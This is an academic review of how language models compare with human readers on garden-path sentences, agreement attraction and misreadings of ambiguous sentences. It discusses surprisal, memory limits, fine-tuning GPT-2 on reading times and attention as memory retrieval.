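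More context lowered GPT-2's surprisal most for proper names, but it did not reliably improve the fit to reading times for names. The fit improved reliably only for other words, including ordinary nouns and verbs. This is consistent with Oh and Linzen's claim that models recall names better than readers do, even though readers also benefit from a long context.

A gentler way to limit memory is to make distant words count for less. A transformer computes a score for each earlier word and converts the scores into attention weights by an exponential function. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tested a method called ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance:

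new score = old score − m × distance

The network computes these weights separately in parts called attention heads, each with its own value of m. In their model, the values ranged from 1/4 to 1/256. For a word 20 tokens back, the steepest slope (1/4) lowers the score by 5, which makes the weight about 150 times smaller before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The gentlest slope (1/256) lowers the weight by only about 8 per cent. Some heads therefore sharply reduce the weight of distant words, while others barely reduce it over the length of a sentence.

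Clark and colleagues found that adding ALiBi, a recency bias, to a model after training worsened its overall fit to reading times. A model trained with ALiBi from the start fit better than an ordinary model by more than 400 units of log-likelihood. That gain is spread over about 730,000 reading times, so the improvement for each one is tiny. A different recency bias, from Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli, did not improve the overall fit, whether or not it was present during training. De Varda and Marelli had reported better predictions with it, but they had chosen its strength to fit reading times.

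Thamma and Heilbron, in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, used a forgetting rule closer to theories of human memory. Their models remembered roughly the last three to seven words perfectly, and older words faded along a fixed curve. These models predicted text slightly better than otherwise identical models that did not forget, and after training on 100 million words they scored 2.3 percentage points higher on a grammar test. But they fitted both self-paced reading times and eye movements worse. Researchers usually explain a better model's poorer fit by its memorisation of rare words, but that did not account for this result.

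These findings may be compatible if readers quickly lose the exact wording of a text but retain its people and topics. ALiBi's mixture of slopes can allow for both this rapid loss and this retention, but a single forgetting curve cannot. Oh and Linzen acknowledge that existing methods are crude because they make forgetting depend only on distance or word frequency. They suggest models that forget whole phrases, or that confuse similar items when searching memory. William Timkey and Linzen have built a small network of the second kind, with a single attention head, that reproduces some of the interference similar nouns cause for readers.

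Most of these studies tested ordinary text, where the mismatch is already small. An improvement there is weak evidence that the same changes would work for garden-path sentences, where the models would have to predict a slowdown many times larger.

### Training on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether surprisal from any neural language model could produce garden-path effects as large as those in humans. They tried to make such a model by fine-tuning GPT-2, which means training it further, so that its surprisal would predict how long people spent reading each word of Huang and colleagues' garden-path sentences and their controls.

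At each training step, the procedure estimates how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, using only words outside the critical region (the disambiguating word and the two after it). It uses that rate to predict reading times for all words, including the critical ones, then adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between predicted and observed times. It also penalizes changes in the rate from its original value. Without this penalty, training lowered GPT-2's surprisal on the easy words, which raised the rate and so lengthened the predicted times for the critical words.

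A model can fit its training sentences by memorising them, so Yoshida and colleagues tested each version on new ones. In each of 23 rounds, they held out one garden-path sentence of each type, with its control. They trained only on sentences that shared no ambiguous verb or critical-region word with the held-out ones. They predicted the slowdown in the test sentences using the rate estimated from ordinary filler sentences, as earlier studies had done.

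The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after the disambiguating word. The last column comes from models that Yoshida and colleagues trained on only one type of garden path and tested on new sentences of that type.

| Sentence type | Before fine-tuning | After training on all three types | After training on that type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR ("The girl fed the lamb remained calm") | 7% | 73% | 67% |
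| NP/S ("The girl found the lamb remained calm") | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| NP/Z ("When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm") | 15% | 73% | 54% |

After fine-tuning on all three types, the model predicted the order of difficulty found in readers, whereas the original model had predicted the largest effect for NP/Z. The tuned models' surprisals also fitted reading times better on three collections of ordinary text not used in training.

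Training on MV/RR sentences alone also raised the model's predicted slowdown for the other types, from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for NP/S sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 milliseconds for NP/Z. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something general about garden paths. But the two predictions are nearly equal, although people slow down much more for NP/Z. Judging by the percentages in the table, the model predicted about the full slowdown for NP/S and only about two fifths of it for NP/Z. It may have learned to assign lower probabilities to unexpected verbs in general, without learning what makes one type of garden path harder than another.

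The tuned model was worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on a collection of stories rose from 53 to 80. A perplexity of 80 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely tokens. The increase adds about 0.6 bits to the average surprisal of a token. Accuracy on a grammar test fell only slightly, from 82 to 80 per cent.

Yoshida and colleagues also looked for a kind of difficulty that their method could not reproduce, and chose object relative clauses. Many psychologists attribute the slow reading of "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" to memory, because the reader has to connect the verb with a noun further back. Ordinary surprisal predicts that "attacked" is read faster there than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", because a verb is more expected after "the senator".

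Fine-tuning on such phrases had limited success. Even the largest of the three GPT-2s, which did best, predicted only 22 per cent of the human slowdown at the verb. In most cases, the training also worsened predictions for ordinary text. This suggests that fine-tuning cannot easily turn every kind of difficulty into surprisal. But the result covers only one method and a small set of sentences, and Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more varied training data would improve it.

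### What an existence proof proves

Yoshida and colleagues provide a counterexample to a common argument that surprisal probably could not explain garden-path effects, since every language model tested until then had badly underestimated them. Their best model still misses between 17 and 27 per cent of the slowdown. They call it an existence proof because it shows that a model of this kind can exist, but readers' own probabilities may not be like the model's.

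The success also creates a problem for surprisal theory, as Yoshida and colleagues point out. If researchers may choose any training procedure, they might be able to construct a model to fit whatever reading times they find. No result could then count against the theory. Cotterell gives a mathematical version of this worry. Take any measure of how difficult each possible next word is, and define a language model from it:

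P(word | context) = 2^(−difficulty) / Z

Z is the sum of 2^(−difficulty) over all possible next words, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The surprisal of each word is then its difficulty plus log₂ Z, which is constant for a given context. If a context allows three words with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, log₂ Z is about −0.19, so their surprisals are about 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. For any other set of difficulties, surprisal would also match difficulty exactly, apart from the constant.

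A garden-path effect is a comparison between two contexts, and the constant can differ between them, so this formula alone does not guarantee the right effect. But an experiment usually measures only one next word in each context. A model can give that word almost any probability and divide the rest among untested words, so some model will still fit the results.

Cotterell argues that researchers used to avoid this problem by assuming that the right model was the one that best matched the statistics of real text. This assumption made surprisal theory testable, because models that predict text better should also predict reading times better. But the largest models predict text better and reading times worse, so researchers need another reason to prefer one model's probabilities to another's.

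Cotterell compares fine-tuning on reading times to a failed search in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. They explained Mercury's stray orbit the same way, proposing a planet called Vulcan, which did not exist. Adding a planet could explain either orbit, so astronomers had to find the planet to confirm the explanation. Similarly, a model adjusted to fit garden-path reading times needs to correctly predict something it was not adjusted to fit.

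I think this criticism is somewhat too harsh. Cotterell's formula guarantees a model that fits known results, but not one that predicts reading times for new sentences after training on fewer than 2,000 words. The tuned models did that, and they improved on ordinary text. But these predictions all concern one measure, self-paced reading time, so they do not show that the model and the reader share a process. If readers spend extra time repairing a sentence, fine-tuning could make a model assign low probability to the words where they slow down. The model would then predict the delay in new sentences without doing any repair.

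Yoshida and colleagues propose two ways to make surprisal theory easier to refute. One is to restrict which models count, for example by allowing only those trained on as much text as a person experiences, or by ruling out training on reading times. A strict version of this restriction would exclude their own tuned models. The other is to claim that readers hold several structures in mind with different probabilities, and to look for evidence of this in the brain. Surprisal and reanalysis would then be rival explanations, because a reader who already has the correct structure in mind does not need to build it afterwards.

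Cotterell favours the first approach, with limits that researchers justify independently of the reading times they want to explain. Hahn and colleagues' forgetting rule nearly meets this standard, although Cotterell notes that they applied it to GPT-2, whose probabilities have no such justification. De Varda and Marelli's recency bias does not meet it, because they fitted the bias to reading times. The same question of independent justification arises when researchers fine-tune models on people's choices in psychological experiments.

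Yoshida and colleagues evaluated the tuned models only on self-paced reading times. Rereading would be a particularly useful test, because in the eye-tracking study of the same sentences, ordinary GPT-2's predictions were roughly right for forward reading but badly wrong for rereading.

Fine-tuning could therefore worsen GPT-2's prediction for forward reading, which was already close to human data. At the disambiguating word, GPT-2 predicted an effect of 12 milliseconds, and readers showed 17. Fine-tuning multiplied the small model's predicted effects on self-paced reading by roughly 4 to 10. If it increased the forward-reading prediction by the same factor, the predicted effect would reach about 50 to 125 milliseconds. The actual increase could be smaller, because researchers would have to estimate a new rate per bit from the filler sentences.

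A tuned model that correctly predicted both forward reading and rereading times would be strong evidence for the one-stage account. Such a result would also weaken the argument that no curve relating surprisal to rereading time can fit both easy and hard sentences, because that argument relied on GPT-2's original probabilities. If the model predicted rereading times correctly but greatly overestimated forward reading times, it would be more likely that fine-tuning had raised the surprisal of a single word to account for time readers spend on repair.

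## Do models and people make agreement errors for the same reason?

Ordinary language models badly underestimate the difficulty of garden-path sentences, but they long seemed to match people on agreement attraction. People often miss the error in "The key to the cabinets were rusty", and models give "were" a higher probability after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet". Psychologists have an unusually detailed account of why people make this mistake, so researchers can compare the steps that lead to the error as well as the error itself.

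### When people make the error

Attraction is common in speech and also appears in edited text. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) gives an example based on a 1982 remark by Ronald Reagan: "The sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand." Experimenters can produce such errors by asking people to repeat a fragment and finish the sentence. After fragments like "The key to the cabinets", people wrongly use a plural verb about 13 per cent of the time. After "The keys to the cabinet", they wrongly use a singular verb only about 3 per cent of the time.

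Readers show a similar pattern. In one of Wagers and colleagues' self-paced reading experiments, 60 people read sentences like the ones below. The table shows the average reading time for the word after the verb ("rusty").

| Verb | "The key to the cabinet …" | "The key to the cabinets …" |
|---|---|---|
| was (correct) | 314 ms | 321 ms |
| were (wrong) | 416 ms | 358 ms |

The wrong verb slowed readers by about 100 milliseconds after "cabinet" but by less than 40 after "cabinets". In a separate experiment, 16 people had two seconds to judge whether each sentence was acceptable. They accepted the wrong verb 25 per cent of the time after a singular noun and 55 per cent after a plural one. They accepted the correct verb 93 per cent of the time after a singular noun and 91 per cent after a plural one.

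Human attraction is therefore asymmetric in two ways. It occurs with singular subjects but is weak or absent with plural ones, and in reading it makes wrong verbs seem better without making correct verbs seem worse. Some earlier experiments had found that a plural noun also slows readers down in correct sentences. In Wagers and colleagues' data, this slowdown began before the verb appeared, so they argue that it comes from plural nouns taking longer to read rather than from attraction.

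Attraction also occurs when the other noun is not between the subject and the verb. In "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will probably win a Grammy", the subject of "praise" is "reviewer", and "musicians" comes before both. The wrong verb slowed readers by 62 milliseconds at the next word when the sentence began with the singular "musician", but by only 10 milliseconds when it began with "musicians". In a larger experiment with the same sentences, the reduction was smaller, and there was none when the subject was the plural "reviewers".

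### Searching memory for the subject

Reading times count against an older explanation, that the plural feature of "cabinets" sometimes spreads to the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets", so that people remember the subject as plural. If so, "was" should sometimes look wrong to them and slow them down about as much as attraction speeds them up at "were", but Wagers and colleagues found no such slowdown. The explanation also makes it hard to explain attraction from "musicians", which is not part of the phrase "the reviewer".

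They favour cue-based retrieval, in which the reader searches memory for the verb's subject. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, describe a version in which the search begins only when something goes wrong. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", it works like this:

1. The reader stores "the key" in memory as a singular noun in subject position, and "the cabinets" as a plural noun in another position.
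2. Because the subject is singular, the reader expects a singular verb.
3. The plural verb "were" contradicts this expectation, so the reader searches memory for a noun that is both plural and a subject.
4. Neither noun has both features. "The key" is a subject but not plural, and "the cabinets" is plural but not a subject.
5. Usually the reader retrieves "the key", notices the error and slows down. Sometimes the reader retrieves "the cabinets" instead and reads on without noticing.

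In "The key to the cabinet were rusty", "the cabinet" is neither plural nor a subject, so the reader rarely retrieves it and usually notices the error. In "The key to the cabinets was rusty", the verb is the one the reader expected, so the reader does not start a search. Even if readers searched at every verb, "the key" would match everything that "was" requires, so they would seldom retrieve "the cabinets".

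Explaining the difference between singular and plural subjects requires a further assumption. Some linguists hold that only plural nouns carry a number feature in memory. In "The keys to the cabinet was rusty", "the cabinet" would then have no number feature to attract the verb.

Next-word prediction could account for step 2, but steps 3 to 5 describe a memory search that makes particular mistakes. If a model has only the prediction of a singular verb in common with people, it should assign "were" the same probability after "cabinet" and "cabinets". To reproduce attraction, it also needs something that lets the wrong noun interfere.

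### Early results

In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg trained LSTMs to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. The networks could do this even with other nouns between the subject and the verb, but they made more errors when one of those nouns was plural and the subject was not. People make more errors after "The demo tape from the popular rock singers" than after "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers". In 2018, Linzen and Brian Leonard found that the networks did the opposite.

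Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, instead used LSTMs that had learned only to predict the next word. They simulated six experiments on people, four of which asked participants to complete a sentence. For those, they calculated the chance of an error from the probabilities of the two verb forms:

chance of error = P(are) / [P(is) + P(are)]

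If a network gives "is" a probability of 0.09 and "are" 0.01 after a singular subject, the chance of an error is 10 per cent when only those two verbs are considered.

The networks reproduced the main result of three experiments. This time they made more errors after "from the popular rock singers", as people do. They also reproduced the attraction effect that Wagers and colleagues found in sentences like "The musicians who the reviewer praise", although Arehalli and Linzen averaged surprisal over the whole sentence instead of measuring it at the verb.

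One of the failures involves phrases like "The threat to the presidents of the company", where "presidents" is closer to "threat" in the sentence structure, but "company" is closer to the upcoming verb. People's choice of verb depends more on whether "presidents" is singular or plural, while the networks' choice depended more on whether "company" was. The networks apparently gave more weight to word order, and people to structure.

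### Eleven transformers and eight conditions

Early tests of transformers also mostly found human-like attraction. But these studies tested only phrases like "to the cabinets", often used only GPT-2, and did not check the conditions in which people show no attraction. A model could have passed if any plural noun made any plural verb more probable. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) applied a stricter test, comparing eleven transformers with the results of Wagers and colleagues. The models came from four families (GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma) and had up to 4 billion parameters.

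Each sentence had eight versions. The subject was singular or plural, the verb was correct or wrong, and the other noun matched the subject in number or didn't. Attraction is possible only when the two nouns differ in number.

The models did well with prepositional phrases. In sentences like "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly were designed", the wrong verb had an average surprisal of 12.7 bits. Changing "poster" to "posters" lowered the average to 10.4 bits, and surprisal fell in every model. For correct verbs, making the second noun singular or plural changed the average by about 0.1 bits or less.

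The one discrepancy was a small effect in sentences like "The slogans on the poster unsurprisingly was designed". Attraction lowered the average surprisal of "was" by 0.4 bits, and the effect was statistically significant in nine of the eleven models. This may not be a mistake, because Wagers and colleagues used only singular subjects in their experiments with prepositional phrases, and two studies of sentence production have found attraction with plural subjects.

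Surprisal predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size, as it does with garden paths. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, a 2.4-bit drop in surprisal would save a reader about 5 milliseconds. In the experiment that von der Malsburg and Padó used for comparison, readers were 32 milliseconds faster at the word after the verb.

The results were much worse for sentences where the other noun comes first. The table shows one example in all eight versions. The numbers are the verb's average surprisal in bits across all such sentences and all eleven models, calculated from von der Malsburg and Padó's regression results.

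| Subject and verb | Nouns with the same number | Nouns with different numbers | Change in models | Attraction in readers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, correct | The marine who the officer wants: 11.81 | The marines who the officer wants: 11.93 | +0.1 | No |
| Singular, wrong | The marine who the officer want: 15.48 | The marines who the officer want: 14.57 | −0.9 | Yes |
| Plural, correct | The marines who the officers want: 10.96 | The marine who the officers want: 10.14 | −0.8 | No |
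| Plural, wrong | The marines who the officers wants: 18.24 | The marine who the officers wants: 17.69 | −0.5 | No |

Readers show attraction only in the second row, but on average the models also predict easier reading in the third and fourth. The prediction for the third row is particularly odd because the verb is correct. If a singular "marine" interfered at all, it should make the plural "want" harder to read.

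The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages do not show. In the first row, some models predicted easier reading, some harder reading and some no change. None of the three XGLM models showed the human effect in the second row, but ten of the eleven models showed the odd effect in the third. No model reproduced the whole human pattern, and von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement.

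The human data cannot rule out every small effect. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a drop of 0.8 bits would shorten reading time by less than 2 milliseconds, and Wagers and colleagues' estimates for these comparisons were uncertain by around 15 milliseconds. But if a drop of 0.9 bits corresponds to the 30 to 50 milliseconds by which attraction reduced readers' slowdown, a drop of 0.8 bits should reduce it by almost as much, and readers showed no sign of this.

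The table also suggests that the odd effects may have little to do with agreement. After "The marine who the officer", the wrong verb's surprisal is 3.7 bits higher than the correct verb's. After "The marines who the officer", it is only 2.6 bits higher, so the correct verb's advantage shrinks. With the plural subject "officers", the difference is 7.3 bits after "marines" and 7.6 after "marine", so the advantage does not shrink. Instead, both verb forms become more probable when the sentence begins with "The marine".

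By this measure, the average model has the human asymmetry between singular and plural subjects. Surprisal theory still makes a wrong prediction, because it bases reading time on the probability of the word itself, not a comparison between two forms. But the wrong prediction is weaker evidence that the models work out agreement differently from people, because something else about a singular first noun could cause it, such as how strongly the noun leads a model to expect a verb like "want".

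Von der Malsburg and Padó consider whether the models struggled because "want" is harder to predict than "was". If so, larger models should have matched people more closely, since they generally predict text better. But the Gemma models, which include the largest one tested, differed from people the most. The models closest to people came from the GPT family, which was trained mainly on English, while the other families are multilingual. This difference in training could matter, although it had no visible effect with prepositional phrases.

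### Are models more or less prone to attraction?

Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, found models far more prone to attraction than people. They varied how close the other noun was to the verb while keeping the sentence about the same length:

- Close: "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climb."
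- Far: "The writer who knows the journalists the most climb."

Both sentences are wrong because the writer is the one who climbs. People saw the words one at a time and pressed a button to say whether the sentence was correct. One model was an open imitation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. Another was a version of T5, a transformer that rewrites text, further trained to correct grammar.

When the plural noun was right before the verb, both models did little better than chance, while people mostly noticed the error. T5 did much better when the noun was further away, but people's error rate on such sentences stayed about the same. As in Arehalli and Linzen's result with "the presidents of the company", the networks depended more than people on the noun nearest the verb.

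Other results suggest that models are less prone to attraction than people. In von der Malsburg and Padó's data, "was" has about 5 bits less surprisal than "were" after fragments like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", so "was" is roughly 30 times as probable. A model choosing between the two forms at those odds would err about 3 per cent of the time. People err about 13 per cent of the time when they complete similar fragments.

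At least four differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

- **Scoring.** Zacharopoulos and colleagues counted the GPT-style model as wrong whenever it gave the wrong verb a higher probability than the correct one. A model that always gives the wrong verb 40 per cent would make no errors by this rule, and one that gives it 60 per cent would make nothing but errors. If the models chose verbs at random according to these probabilities, the error rates would be 40 and 60 per cent.
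- **Sentences.** Zacharopoulos and colleagues generated their sentences automatically and kept only those that the GPT-style model found harder to predict than the median. They did not select sentences that were hard for people. They also used only five sentences for each combination of conditions.
- **Participants.** They excluded 20 of the 54 participants for poor performance, including anyone who got less than 70 per cent right on the main task. This removes people who are unusually prone to attraction, though the results were similar when they included everyone. Participants were also looking for errors and got feedback after every sentence, unlike people who are simply finishing a sentence aloud.
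- **Models.** Size matters, at least for some models. Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, found that larger T5 models handle agreement better than smaller ones, especially with singular subjects, but still imperfectly.

The question therefore probably has no single answer. A fairer comparison would ask people and models to complete the same sentence fragments, and would sample each model's answers from its probabilities. It would also vary the distance between the noun and the verb, because the studies that varied word order found the clearest differences between people and networks.

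### Attention as a memory search

Similar errors would be stronger evidence of a shared cause if models also searched for the subject in a similar way to people. *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) proposes that they do. A transformer's attention to each earlier word depends on how well that word's key vector matches the current word's query vector. The query resembles the cues a verb provides in cue-based retrieval, and the keys resemble the features of nouns in memory. Psychologists choose features such as "plural" and "subject" by hand, but a transformer learns its own by predicting text.

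Ryu and Lewis studied the smallest GPT-2 and picked out attention heads that tended to link verbs with their subjects. At the verb, these heads divided their attention more evenly when another noun resembled the subject the verb called for. Researchers measure this spread by entropy:

entropy = −Σ weight × log₂(weight)

If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to "key" and 10 per cent to "cabinets", the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it divides its attention equally, the entropy is 1 bit. Higher entropy means more competition between the nouns, which cue-based retrieval predicts when two nouns partly match. GPT-2's surprisal also fell at the wrong verb, so both the output and part of the computation resembled the human account.

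One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If each one performs a memory search, GPT-2 makes 144 searches at every word, whereas theories of human memory allow one or two. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, therefore built a network with a single attention head and trained it on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They did not specify which words it should attend to, but at a verb it gave the most attention to the subject far more often than chance.

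They tested it on sentences from an experiment by Anna Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg, which extends attraction from grammar to meaning. People find "The drawer with the knife really cuts" less implausible than "The drawer with the handle really cuts", although a drawer cannot cut in either case. Cue-based retrieval explains this in the same way as agreement attraction, because "knife" matches what "cuts" requires of a subject. Timkey and Linzen predicted how often people would reject a verb from the share of attention that went to the subject:

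predicted rejection rate = attention to subject / (attention to subject + attention to other noun)

The network predicted both kinds of attraction. When the verb was wrong in both grammar and meaning, the two effects added up, as they do in people. But even without an attracting noun, the network predicted a rejection rate of only 53 to 56 per cent, while people rejected 75 to 90 per cent of such sentences. It also predicted a stronger effect for grammar than for meaning, although the two were about equally strong in people.

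GPT-2's surprisals matched the direction of both human effects. On the cue-based account, people check whether a noun agrees with the verb and whether it makes sense as the subject in a single memory search. In GPT-2, one attention head was sensitive to whether the other noun agreed with the verb but not to whether it made sense as the subject, and another head had the opposite pattern. GPT-2 can therefore produce the same combined effect from parts that respond to different features.

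Timkey and Linzen's network is closer to the theory, but it retrieves a weighted blend of earlier words, whereas a person in the theory retrieves one noun or the other. If people retrieve a single noun, their reading times at "were" in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" should be a mixture of long times, when they notice the error, and ordinary times, when they don't. If they retrieve a blend, most times should fall in between. Average reading times cannot distinguish these possibilities, but the full distribution might.

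### Plurals that only look plural

Languages with more word endings provide another test, because one form of a noun can have several uses. In Russian, *večerinki* can mean "parties" as the subject of a sentence or "of a party", but after a preposition such as *dlja* ("for"), only the singular meaning is possible. Natalia Slioussar found that Russian speakers still make more agreement errors after this singular form than after the true plural in the same position, *večerinok*, which does not look like a subject. This happened both when they produced sentences and when they read them. Cue-based retrieval can explain this result if memory stores every feature a form could have, including those the context rules out.

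Turk and Neu tested a Russian model from the GPT-2 family on these sentences and did not find the human pattern. The wrong verb was about equally surprising after both forms. When the noun was a true plural that also looked like a possible subject, the model showed ordinary attraction. Turk and Neu suggest that models rely more on the context, which makes clear that *večerinki* is singular here, while people are more easily misled by its form.

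The results for other languages were mixed. In English, people make more errors after "the statue in the elf's gardens" than after "the statue in the elves' garden", because "elves'" cannot be a subject. In GPT-2, likewise, a plural "gardens" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb nearly four times as much as a plural "elves'". In Turkish, whether a form is ambiguous doesn't affect people's errors. It had no clear effect on the model's surprisals either, but these varied so much between sentences that the match is weak evidence of a similarity. In German, people make more errors after the ambiguous article *die* than after *den*. Attraction in the model was about equally strong after both articles, though Turk and Neu count German as a success.

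### Do models copy people's errors?

Models might also show attraction because their training text contains people's agreement errors. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise this possibility and point out that it could explain why models from the same family, which share much of their training, make similar predictions. A model would then only have to learn that writers sometimes put "were" after "The key to the cabinets", without any faulty memory search. A similar doubt applies to models' moral answers, since the training text also contains people's moral judgements.

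Human writing contains agreement errors that models could copy. Wagers and colleagues found examples in published academic writing, including "errors that classification software make", which has the same structure as "The musicians who the reviewer praise". The models' low error rates are also consistent with copying, because writers and editors correct many of the mistakes that people make in speech.

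The Russian result counts against copying as the whole explanation. If writers make the same errors as Slioussar's participants and models copy them, a Russian model should show this pattern too. But writers may correct these errors more often, or the model Turk and Neu used may be too small to have learned a rare pattern.

Even if copying explains ordinary attraction, it does not explain why models predict effects that people do not show, such as the lower surprisal of "want" in "The marine who the officers want".

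Researchers could test whether a model copies agreement errors from writers by counting those errors in public training text. In von der Malsburg and Padó's study, a plural noun in a prepositional phrase lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, which makes the verb about five times as probable. If the model is only copying, writers should use the wrong plural verb about five times as often after phrases like "the slogan on the posters" as after "the slogan on the poster". A much smaller ratio in the training text would mean that the model adds interference.

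A stronger test would be to correct the agreement errors in a large body of text and train two otherwise identical models, one on the original text and one on the corrected version. If models make attraction errors only because they copy them from their training text, the second model should not make them. The text would have to be corrected carefully, because programs that identify a verb's subject can also mistake a nearby noun for the subject, and so might miss the attraction errors.

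Researchers could also add errors that people rarely make, such as "The keys to the cabinet was rusty", to a model's training text and see how easily the model learns them. A model that only copies should learn these errors as easily as typical human errors if both are equally common in its training text. If a model learned the typical human errors more easily, or made them even after training on corrected text, the cause would lie in how it processes sentences. Researchers would still have to look inside the model to find out whether that process resembles a person's search through memory.

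## How models and people misread ambiguous sentences

Reading times show where people have trouble with a sentence, but not what they finally take it to mean. After reading all of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people say that the man hunted the deer. The sentence leaves open what he hunted, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran". Language models often give the same wrong answer, and researchers can look for the cause much more directly in a model than in a person.

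### Readings that linger

In 2001, Kiel Christianson and colleagues gave people 24 sentences like this one and asked two questions about each. *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that people wrongly answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" about 60 per cent of the time. Nearly 90 per cent of the time, they also correctly said that the deer ran. Many must have understood "the deer" as the subject of "ran" while still taking it as the object of "hunted", although no grammatical structure allows both. In one experiment, adding a comma after "hunted" raised correct answers to the first question from 35 to 73 per cent.

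*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) describes two explanations from psychology. In one, readers keep both structures in mind and the two compete. In the other, readers settle for an interpretation that is good enough for most purposes and never finish working out the structure.

Alternatively, readers may understand the structure and make a sensible guess. A man who is hunting while a deer runs into the woods is probably hunting the deer. The strictly accurate answer is "not necessarily", but participants can only choose yes or no, and researchers count "yes" as wrong.

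### Structure, plausibility or the verb?

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested three reasons why people might answer wrongly, each with a change to the sentence that should help if the reason is right:

- **Structure.** Readers first attach "the deer" to "hunted" and do not fully undo it. "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" should then be easier, because it never invites the mistake.
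- **Plausibility.** Readers connect a noun with a verb whenever the combination makes sense. "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods" should then be easier.
- **The verb.** Hunting implies that something is hunted, so readers look for an object. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" should then be easier, because a boy who "washed" washed himself.

Ten people answered each of 456 combinations of a sentence and a question. Each participant read only one test sentence, at one word every half second, and had five seconds to answer. They correctly answered 95 per cent of the simple questions, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37 per cent of the questions about the misleading interpretation. The results supported all three hypotheses, and plausibility had a stronger effect than structure or the verb.

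For sentences like the one about the deer, however, changing the order of the clauses raised accuracy only from 13 to 19 per cent, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Most of the wrong answers about these sentences therefore do not depend on a garden path. Clause order had a much clearer effect with verbs like "wash", for which "no" is strictly correct, so sentences with such verbs are better evidence that a wrong structure lingers. Christianson's sentences included some of these verbs, which may partly explain why the comma helped so much.

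Amouyal and colleagues asked models from five families the same questions. Each prompt included a few solved examples, none of which were garden-path sentences. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78 per cent, well above people. The models' accuracy generally rose and fell with the same three factors. Larger models were also more like people in which sentences they got wrong most often, whereas larger models usually fit human reading times less well.

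Shared knowledge could explain part of this agreement. Anyone who knows that people hunt deer and not children will answer "yes" more often about the deer, whether or not they have misread the sentence. Amouyal and colleagues also used GPT-4's plausibility ratings to choose some of the sentences, which may have increased the agreement between models and people.

A paraphrasing test helps to separate guessing from misreading. The models had to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all got more than 90 per cent right when the clauses were in the easier order, but every model did worse on the garden-path versions. A model that understood the structure and only guessed what the man was hunting should do equally well on both. Models therefore sometimes get the structure wrong. But a model's probability of answering the question correctly only moderately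 predicted whether it would paraphrase the sentence correctly, so the two kinds of error probably have partly different causes.

### Seven kinds of difficult sentence

*Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2026) extended the comparison to seven structures and 31 models. Four of the structures are garden paths. The other three are hard because they contain nested clauses, several negations or two similar nouns. GPT-5 averaged 93.7 per cent on those three but 46.8 per cent on the garden paths.

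These scores come from GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, when it writes little intermediate reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the high-effort scores calculated from the reported changes.

| Structure | Example | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path: NP/Z | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13 | 32 | 87 |
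| Garden path: noun or verb | The complex houses married soldiers. | 19 | 45 | 81 |
| Garden path: NP/S | The policeman saw the lights were off. | 30 | 45 | 92 |
| Garden path: MV/RR | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 42 | 65 | 94 |
| Several negations | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28 | 83 | 82 |
| Nested clauses | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32 | 98 | 98 |
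| Similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 37 | 100 | 99 |

People found all seven structures hard. With high effort, GPT-5's average on the garden paths rose to nearly 89 per cent, so it struggles mainly when answering quickly. But reasoning first lowered the smallest Qwen model's scores by between 28 and 51 percentage points on each type of garden path. GPT-5 was the newest model tested and is no longer the strongest available, so these scores may not hold for current models.

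Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation. This would fit Oh and Linzen's view that models differ from people largely because they remember more. The suggestion is untested, and the results for NP/Z sentences do not support it well. At low effort, GPT-5 did no better on "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" than on the garden-path version. It may have been guessing that the man was hunting the deer.

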